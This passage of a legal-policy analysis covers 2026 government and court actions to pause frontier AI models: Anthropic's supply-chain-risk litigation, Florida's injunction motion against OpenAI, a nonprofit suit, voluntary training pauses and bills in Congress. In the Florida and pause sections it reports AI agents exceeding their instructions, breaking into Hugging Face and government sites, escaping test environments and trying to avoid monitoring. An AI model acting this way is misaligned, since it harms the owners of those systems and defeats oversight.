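The new classifier may mean that the government had found a real weakness, or that a company will agree to a great deal to get its main product switched back on. Settlements in Section 10(j) cases are ambiguous in the same way.

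### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, the day the Commerce Department relaxed the ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities in advance. The government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release. OpenAI then sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them.

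OpenAI's own tests had put Sol below the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. The model had found possible starting points for attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working attack. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it hoped to make the model generally available within weeks. It did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

A June 2 executive order had directed federal agencies to design a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. That system did not exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised.

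The staged release caused far less disruption than the Fable 5 ban because nobody yet depended on Sol. It is unclear how voluntary the release was, since two weeks earlier OpenAI had watched the government force a competitor's best models offline. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics also objected that the approach had no published criteria and no appeal, so a company the government turned away would not know what to change or whom to ask.

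### Anthropic v. Department of War

The earlier contract dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The department had used the models since 2024. Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for which it said Claude was not safe enough. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both exceptions, and it publicly refused.

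On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, one of which defines the term as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The government had never applied the label to an American company.

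Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, on March 9 and asked for an immediate restraining order. Judge Rita Lin treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction to give the government time to respond. The government filed its response on March 17, Anthropic replied on March 20, and the government answered again on the morning of March 24. Lin held a hearing that afternoon. She granted the injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

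The government's main evidence was a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had led many of the contract talks. He wrote that Anthropic could poison Claude's training data or leave hidden "backdoors" in the model. He also wrote that the company had become more of a risk by acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Anthropic first saw this memo in the government's court filing. In reply, one of its executives swore that once Claude was running on the government's secure systems, the company could not access it, change it or shut it down. Michael filed another statement but did not dispute that claim. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said he was not aware that the department had any information to the contrary. He also conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

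Lin also noticed a contradiction in the dates. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Like the Irish judge in the Grok case, Lin could follow all this without understanding how the model worked. She compared sworn statements and asked each side to respond to the other. It helped that the main technical question, whether Anthropic could access a deployed model, had a yes-or-no answer. One of the questions in June, whether weaker models found the same flaws, also had a yes-or-no answer, which either side could have found by testing.

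### How Lin applied the four factors

Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on several grounds. The government appeared to have punished it for publicly criticizing the department, which the First Amendment forbids. The designation probably did not fit the statute, which targets saboteurs, not suppliers who openly insist on contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but the records listed none that he had considered.

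Anthropic was also likely to show that the government should have given it the reasons and a chance to respond before acting. Lin accepted that officials may act first in a real emergency, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But here, the military had used Claude on the disputed terms for more than a year and had given itself six months to remove it.

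On irreparable harm, Lin relied partly on the rule that losing constitutional rights is irreparable in itself. Anthropic also had evidence of commercial damage, including three deals worth more than $180 million in total that fell through shortly before signing. She found these losses probably irreparable too, because the government did not dispute that Anthropic would be unable to recover them from it. If a federal agency wrongly paused a developer's release, the developer could make the same argument, so a judge weighing a pause might have to treat the developer's lost sales as permanent too.

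When the government faces an injunction, courts consider the balance of hardships and the public interest together. The government said it might end up with a sabotaged model in its security systems. Judge Lin answered that she was not making it use Claude. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) restored the situation as it stood on February 27 and left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. Lin set the bond at $100 because the government had not shown that the order would cost it anything, and she delayed the order for a week so that the government could seek a stay.

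Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay.

The government's position then weakened. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Lin noted that the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could get into deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. After five more months of argument, Lin confirmed what she had found in 17 days, ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims and holding that it was entitled to a permanent injunction.

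### A second court disagrees

The other designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing, and Anthropic had to challenge it separately, in the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

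At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed the kind of national security risk the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

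The two courts reviewed somewhat different actions. Lin's case also covered the order to every federal agency and the threatened ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which went well beyond what the military put in its own systems. But the courts also drew different conclusions from the model's unpredictability. Katsas and Rao saw it as a reason to let the Secretary decide. Lin pointed out that every competitor's model was also unpredictable, so this could not explain why the government had singled out Anthropic.

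The D.C. Circuit's approach would let an AI regulator stop any frontier model it chose, and regulators would welcome it. The regulator could point to the limits of what anyone knows about the model and ask the judge to defer. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic (2026) had told the court that it did not receive a formal determination dated March 3 until March 19.

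Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat. By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small number to predict from. For now, one designation is blocked and the other is in force.

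### The two procedures compared

Lin's injunction restrained the government, while the June directive restrained a developer. The table compares how each decision was made.

| | June directive | March injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Took effect on arrival | The government had a week to file its first response |
| Reasons | A letter without specific details | A public opinion of 43 pages |
| Evidence tested by the other side | Privately, after the models were off | Before the ruling, in sworn statements and at a hearing |
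| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, every user in practice | Only the disputed orders; the department could still drop Claude |
| Duration | 18 days, until the Commerce Department was satisfied | Five months, until the final ruling |
| Review | Talks with the department that issued it | Appeal to the Ninth Circuit |

The difference in scope came partly from the lack of notice. With a few days' warning, Anthropic might have found a way to keep serving some American customers, or the government might have realized that its order would cut off everyone.

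### The case for acting without a court

The best argument for executive action is speed. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its launch, while Lin took 17 days to rule, which lawyers regard as fast. If a jailbreak let anyone use a model to attack a power grid, 17 days would be far too long. Arguing about the jailbreak in open court could also teach it to more people.

The government may also know things it can't reveal, such as which foreign hackers are already using a model. Elected officials are accountable for national security in a way that judges are not, which was part of the D.C. Circuit's concern in April.

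These arguments justify a short stop more easily than a long one. The Fable 5 ban lasted 18 days, slightly longer than the full exchange of evidence before Lin, and a 14-day restraining order could have covered most of that time. So the government could have had an immediate stop and a judge's ruling on it in about the same time. Judges can also examine classified evidence in private. In June, though, the evidence Anthropic described was a report from another company, which the government let Anthropic review.

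### Error, favoritism and retaliation

The first argument against government action without a court is that officials make mistakes. Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and the government dropped that claim once it had to defend it. The Fable 5 directive may have rested on a similar mistake about what other models could do. The government never had to defend the directive in public, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account.

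Favoritism is a danger because the government can treat similar companies differently without explaining why. In June it asked OpenAI for a limited launch but ordered Anthropic to cut off people already using its models. There may have been a good reason for the difference, since OpenAI's Sol had not launched and Anthropic's Fable 5 had. But Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the FTC, warned that companies would spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of improving their products.

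Retaliation is harder to detect. Lin found retaliation in the February and March orders largely because the President and Hegseth had announced their motives on social media and Michael had put his in a memo. There is no comparable evidence about the June directive, and by then several agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos. Still, the same administration had tried to punish the company less than four months earlier, and because the letter contained no reasons, customers could not tell whether it was a safety decision or a second punishment.

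An unexplained order can also discourage developers from letting the government test their next models. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any developer would cooperate again if it thought the government's tests were wrong and could still lead to a shutdown. A pause pending review would depend on that cooperation unless Congress made the testing compulsory.

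## The 2026 lawsuits asking courts to halt AI development

State attorneys general and nonprofits cannot stop a model with a letter, as federal officials did with Fable 5, so they have to ask a judge. No federal statute makes it illegal to develop a frontier model without an adequate safety claim. The 2026 plaintiffs therefore relied on general laws against deceptive advertising, unfair business practices and public nuisances.

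### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in the state circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law.

Uthmeier mainly argues that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it is neither. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and one advertising campaign promoted it as dependable help for running a 2,000-acre farm. Uthmeier contrasts these claims with an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. He also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's personal information without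 their parents' involvement.

The complaint has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and Uthmeier wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, says he also asked for court orders, including two that would require OpenAI to stop collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

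A judge could decide much of this by comparing OpenAI's advertisements with its product. But OpenAI could obey both orders and still train new models as fast as it liked.

### ChatGPT as a public nuisance

Uthmeier also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. The state can ask a court to end a public nuisance even if the defendant has broken no specific safety rule. This is the claim in the complaint that comes closest to a general power to stop a dangerous technology.

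States have sued manufacturers for public nuisance before, with mixed results. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. OpenAI would have trouble making the same argument, because it can change ChatGPT or switch it off for any user.

The nuisance theory fits a model already in use much better than one still in training, because Floridians cannot use a model that exists only inside OpenAI. To stop a model's development as a nuisance, the state would have to show that the development itself endangers the public, for instance because AI agents might escape from a test and attack other people's computers.

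### The fight over which court

WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported on July 13 that OpenAI had moved the case to federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Cannon. The complaint refers to the federal law on children's online privacy, but Uthmeier had tried to prevent a move by writing that he was making no federal claim and cited federal statutes only to show what counts as unfair under Florida law.

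Florida asked the federal court to send the negligence suit against OpenAI back to state court. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and said the company was trying to delay the lawsuit, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

The federal judge agreed to return Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims merely because they involved a violation of federal law. The doctrine of "complete preemption", under which federal law governs a subject so fully that courts treat a state claim as a federal one, did not apply either.

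The two sides had spent about two months disputing whether the case belonged in federal or state court, a question that the text of Section 10(j) settles for labor injunctions. The choice of court also affected the test for an injunction, since a federal judge would probably have applied *Winter*, while a Florida judge applies Florida's own test.

### The September motion

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which is Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wanted the judge to order while the case continues:

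- OpenAI may not develop new models without independent safety guardrails.
- Minors in Florida may not use ChatGPT.
- OpenAI may not collect data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and other safeguards.
- OpenAI may not misrepresent how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is.
- ChatGPT must stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and the state also objects to its human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

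Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the guardrails in the first request as "third-party", so safeguards that only OpenAI had checked would not satisfy the order.

That request is by far the broadest, and most of the evidence for it concerned events after the June complaint. Uthmeier cited the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, add that he relied on an Axios report from two days earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for example by escaping from test environments or trying to avoid monitoring.

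These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents within their instructions, but much weaker evidence of harm to people in Florida, because most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused any real-world damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one of the government cases, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to.

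The incidents also don't match the legal claims well. An agent's break-in to another company's systems may show that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading, but the natural remedy for a misleading statement is an order to stop making it. A judge would need a further reason to stop OpenAI from building its next model.

### Using OpenAI's own words

By September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Uthmeier wrote that this was "a rare request for an injunction" because the defendants had publicly endorsed it, and that they had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer toward the Sirens.

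Altman's statements would help Florida more when the judge weighs the harm an order would do than when the judge decides whether OpenAI broke state law. OpenAI can hardly argue that slowing down would be disastrous after its chief executive recommended it, though it could still argue that slowing down alone would be. The statements don't show that OpenAI broke the law, because a company can want rules for its whole industry without admitting that it has deceived anyone.

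OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded publicly that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The concern about singling out one company is reasonable, because customers and researchers could move to competitors that faced no order. But a judge can restrain only the parties to a case, and the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar complaint in the pesticide litigation.

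In separate suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use the facts it provides, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The first argument could defeat Uthmeier's strict-liability claim, which normally requires a defective product, but it would do little against the deception claim, which concerns OpenAI's own statements. A plaintiff in one of the shooting cases is also fighting a free-speech defense.

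Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists the Florida motion as under deliberation and records no ruling on it.

### How the motion fits Florida's test

A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff shows a substantial likelihood of success, likely irreparable harm, no adequate legal remedy such as money damages, and a benefit to the public interest. This test is close to the one in *Winter*. But Florida courts have sometimes excused government plaintiffs from proving irreparable harm when a statute authorizes them to seek the injunction. The consumer-protection act authorizes the attorney general to seek one, which gives Uthmeier an advantage that the Labor Board lost in *Starbucks*.

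That advantage helps most with the requests about children and advertising. If OpenAI is probably collecting young children's data unlawfully, a judge can order it to stop and later check whether it has. The state says tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are under 13, so the harm is local and ongoing.

The request about new models is harder to grant. Even if Florida does not have to prove irreparable harm, it must still connect the development of future models to a probable violation of Florida law. In June, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida", but an order against developing models would affect OpenAI's customers everywhere.

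The order would also be hard to write. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. "Independent safety guardrails" could mean anything from a short outside audit to a permanent monitor with the power to stop training. OpenAI would have to guess which was enough, and could be in contempt of court if it guessed wrong.

Finally, almost four months passed between the complaint and the motion. In the Michigan hospital case, the Sixth Circuit counted a delay of about that length against the Labor Board. Uthmeier has a better excuse, because the case was in federal court for about half that time and several of the incidents had only recently become public. The judge could reasonably grant some of the orders about children and refuse to halt development.

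### The nonprofits' suit in California

On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The nonprofits say the companies' systems spread the means to make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

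Like Uthmeier, the plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Because the suit covers five companies, it partly avoids OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. Foreign developers and smaller American ones would still be free to continue.

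The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue under the statute over violations of other laws. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, a plaintiff could cite anti-hacking laws, but those laws generally require intent, and the developer would answer that it never intended the break-in.

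"Unfair" is broader and less settled. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy the legislature has already adopted. Under the first approach, a judge would have to weigh the benefits of frontier AI against the danger of a biological attack, which is much the same judgment an expert body would make about a safety claim.

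California judges can decline to order a halt to AI development. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a state appeals court refused to use the Unfair Competition Law to oversee how health plans shared financial risk with medical providers, because the remedy would have drawn judges into complex economic policy. The AI companies could use that reasoning to argue that the pace of AI development is a matter for the legislature.

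The nonprofits must also show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, so fear of a future disaster is not enough by itself. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can qualify if it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare a lawsuit. A group that already worked on AI safety could probably show this more easily than one that took up the subject for this case.

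An individual has a harder time getting such an injunction. In 2025 a Hawaii man asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from operating in his state. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), OpenAI replied that possible future harms from AI were not an injury and that an order against one company would not prevent those harms. The Ninth Circuit had rejected the suit against the Large Hadron Collider on similar grounds.

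If the nonprofits win, a judge can grant an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law but generally cannot award damages. To halt development before a final judgment, the nonprofits would need a preliminary injunction. In deciding whether to grant one, California courts consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more while the case continues.

A government plaintiff can get an injunction more easily. *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a California Supreme Court case, set the rule for a local government enforcing an ordinance that specifically provides for injunctions. If the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant rebuts this. The rule resembles the FTC's lighter test for mergers. It would not help private groups such as Public Citizen, which would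 also normally have to post a bond.

Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026. As more governments sue separately, OpenAI becomes more likely to face orders that differ from state to state.

### Narrow orders that courts have granted

At least one court has restrained OpenAI quickly when the plaintiff asked for less than a halt to AI development. On Friday, April 10, 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe sought a temporary restraining order from the San Francisco Superior Court. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she requested a hearing the following Monday and an order requiring OpenAI to explain why a preliminary injunction should not follow. The court ordered OpenAI to keep one user's ChatGPT account blocked.

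Two months earlier, Judge Eumi Lee had stopped OpenAI from calling a feature of its video generator "cameo" while a company named Cameo sued it for trademark infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could keep the feature under another name.

Both orders required specific actions that OpenAI could take without changing a model. If either order was a mistake, OpenAI could restore the account or the name within minutes. The judges also didn't have to predict how an AI system would behave. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a court would stop the training of a frontier model, but they suggest that a cautious plaintiff might begin with a narrow request. Florida might do better to ask the court to keep one named feature away from children than to halt all new models.

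### The companies' voluntary pauses

As these cases began, the companies were stopping some work themselves. OpenAI was the first to pause training, for two weeks, after its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had paused some training too (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

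| When | Company | What it stopped | What continued, or when it would resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI | Parts of its training, for two weeks; the largest planned reinforcement learning runs for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations and customer products continued |
| By September 2 | Anthropic | Some training | Other training continued |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | To resume once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
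| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had to meet OpenAI's own safety bar |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research continued |

The last entry comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

OpenAI's September training pause came before Florida's motion, although accounts differ on the order. OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites on Friday, September 25, and announced the pause within hours. Condon's Associated Press report appeared the next day. Uthmeier filed his motion on Monday, September 28, and Walker and Lotz mention the pause in their article about it.

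The confusion probably arose because OpenAI made a separate announcement on the day of the motion that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and writes that the training pause had come "last week". The motion cannot have caused the training pause, and nothing in these reports suggests it caused the delay.

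### Whether a voluntary pause defeats a request for an order

A defendant can argue that a judge has no reason to forbid conduct it has already stopped. American courts are wary of this argument, since a defendant could stop just long enough to get the lawsuit dismissed. Following *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), they usually ask whether there is a real danger that the violation will happen again.

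OpenAI's pause was temporary. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Under this plan, OpenAI would decide when to restart and what was safe enough, judgments that Florida's motion sought to have someone else check.

The pause weakens the case for acting immediately. If training has already stopped, a judge can take several weeks to hear evidence without the risk growing much. The pause is also some evidence of the company's good faith, especially because OpenAI stopped before the state filed its motion. But much kept running during the pauses, and a pause in training doesn't affect the models that customers already use.

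A judge could take a middle course between relying completely on a voluntary pause and replacing it with a broad ban. A Florida judge could accept a promise from OpenAI to give the state 30 days' notice before resuming a paused training run, modeled on the Irish judge's bargain with X. The company would lose little if it expected a long pause anyway, and the state would have time to return to court. The judge would have to decide what counts as a guardrail only if OpenAI wanted to restart.

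OpenAI stopped training its latest models and kept its business going, so a short order covering the same work would probably not ruin it. Its pause is weaker evidence about the effects of an order with no end date, because a company can end a voluntary pause when a competitor gets ahead.

### The antitrust problem

Competition is also why the companies might prefer to slow down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. An antitrust suit now accuses AI companies of agreeing to slow down.

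The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company is free to slow its own work, but if competitors agree to slow down together, customers may wait longer for better products and have no other supplier to turn to.

Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, and the association could not replace that choice with its own view of what was safe. AI companies could say that a pause of a few weeks is much milder than a lasting ban on price competition, but they would still be asking a court to accept that competition itself was the danger.

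The pauses in the table do not prove an agreement. The companies stopped different work at different times, and in August they disagreed publicly about whether a pause was necessary. Each company may also have paused independently, since both had just learned that their agents had broken into other people's systems. A plaintiff would need better evidence, such as messages in which one company promised to wait if the other did.

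A court order would avoid most of this problem, because a developer that obeys an order it opposed has not made an agreement with its competitors. Florida's motion is directed only at OpenAI, so Altman would have faced little antitrust risk in accepting Uthmeier's invitation to support it. The larger risk would have been commercial, because Anthropic and Google could have carried on.

The nonprofits' suit carries more antitrust risk because it has five defendants. If a judge held a contested hearing and then ordered all five to pause, they would be obeying the court. If they instead negotiated a joint settlement in which each promised to pause as long as the others did, a customer could challenge it as an agreement that antitrust law forbids. A judge's approval might not protect them, particularly if the judge had not found that the law required a pause. Under a statute like Section 10(j),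 an agency could avoid this problem by seeking a separate order against each developer, based on that developer's own safety claim.

### No one waiting to decide

In a Section 10(j) case, an expert agency decides the underlying dispute, but these suits have no such agency to decide whether a paused model is safe. The Florida court would have to decide that itself, and the injunction could last until a trial that might be years away.

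Even that trial would not determine whether OpenAI's next model is safe. The main issues in the Florida case are whether OpenAI misled consumers, mishandled children's data or created a nuisance. The state could prove that the advertisements for ChatGPT were false without showing anything about the next model, and OpenAI could win on every count while preparing to release a dangerous one.

The judge could appoint an independent expert to examine OpenAI's safeguards, which would be better than assessing them alone. But the expert would start with no agreed standard and no permanent staff, and OpenAI would probably dispute every demand for access. Courts sometimes put a case on hold so that a specialized agency can answer a technical question first, but no US agency has the legal authority to give a binding answer about frontier models.

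These lawsuits also face less screening before they are filed. Uthmeier could file his motion without the internal steps that the Labor Board must complete first, and the nonprofits needed only their own lawyers. The lighter screening makes it easier to bring a case that federal officials have ignored, but it gives a judge less reason to trust the plaintiff's technical claims. It also lets several plaintiffs seek orders over the same model. OpenAI could install guardrails that satisfy a judge in Highlands County and then have to defend them again in San Francisco.

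## The bills in Congress and what a Section 10(j) for AI would need

The plaintiffs in Florida and California had no expert agency to decide whether a paused model was safe. Three proposals in Congress would create one inside the Commerce Department, though none had become law by early December 2026. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

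### Three proposals and Amodei's plan

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would rely on independent verification organizations to check models instead of testing them itself. Because this is a licensing system, the regulator could keep a model off the market without showing that it was dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

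The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could also issue emergency orders against models that, in Jacobs's words, "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

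The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model before the government had the standards and evaluators it needed to judge it. A developer could receive an order as poorly explained as the one Anthropic received in June.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It also relies on verification organizations. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer whose model the government blocked could reasonably ask which rule the model had broken.

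In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own legislation in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

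The table adds an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have sent the government to a judge.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | At what stage | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Before release | The model has no approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Before release, or in an emergency | Unacceptable danger; for an emergency order, serious and immediate danger |
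| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government | Not limited to one stage in published summaries | Danger, without binding federal standards |
| Amodei's plan | The government | Training | Risky training |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | A judge, if an attorney general asks | Before release | A verifier finds the product too dangerous |

A refusal under MONITOR would last until the regulator reversed it. An emergency order under SAFE AI would need an end date because it could otherwise outlast the emergency.

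If the Commerce Department stops sales of a model without a court order, the developer has to sue to resume them. Unless Congress provides otherwise, that suit would be under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the judge would mostly ask whether the department had acted arbitrarily. Dow lost its case over 2,4,5-T under a similar standard, even though the judge had serious doubts about the main study. Under Section 10(j), the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop the conduct it objects to.

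### The draft closest to Section 10(j)

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. Under the draft, verification organizations would have monitored the most powerful models continuously and reported to the Commerce Department's AI testing center at least twice a year. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block a product if a verifier found it too dangerous to release.

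This sequence has an advantage over Section 10(j) because the judge would have an outside expert's finding as well as the views of the government's lawyers. After *Starbucks*, Congress would still have to write out the test the judge should apply.

Critics said the draft would override too much state law. LawAI, a legal research group, said in a commentary that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". In July the sponsors moved its central provisions into the first version of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists an emergency power among those provisions and calls that version "a visibility bill at heart". Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

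### What the states can do now

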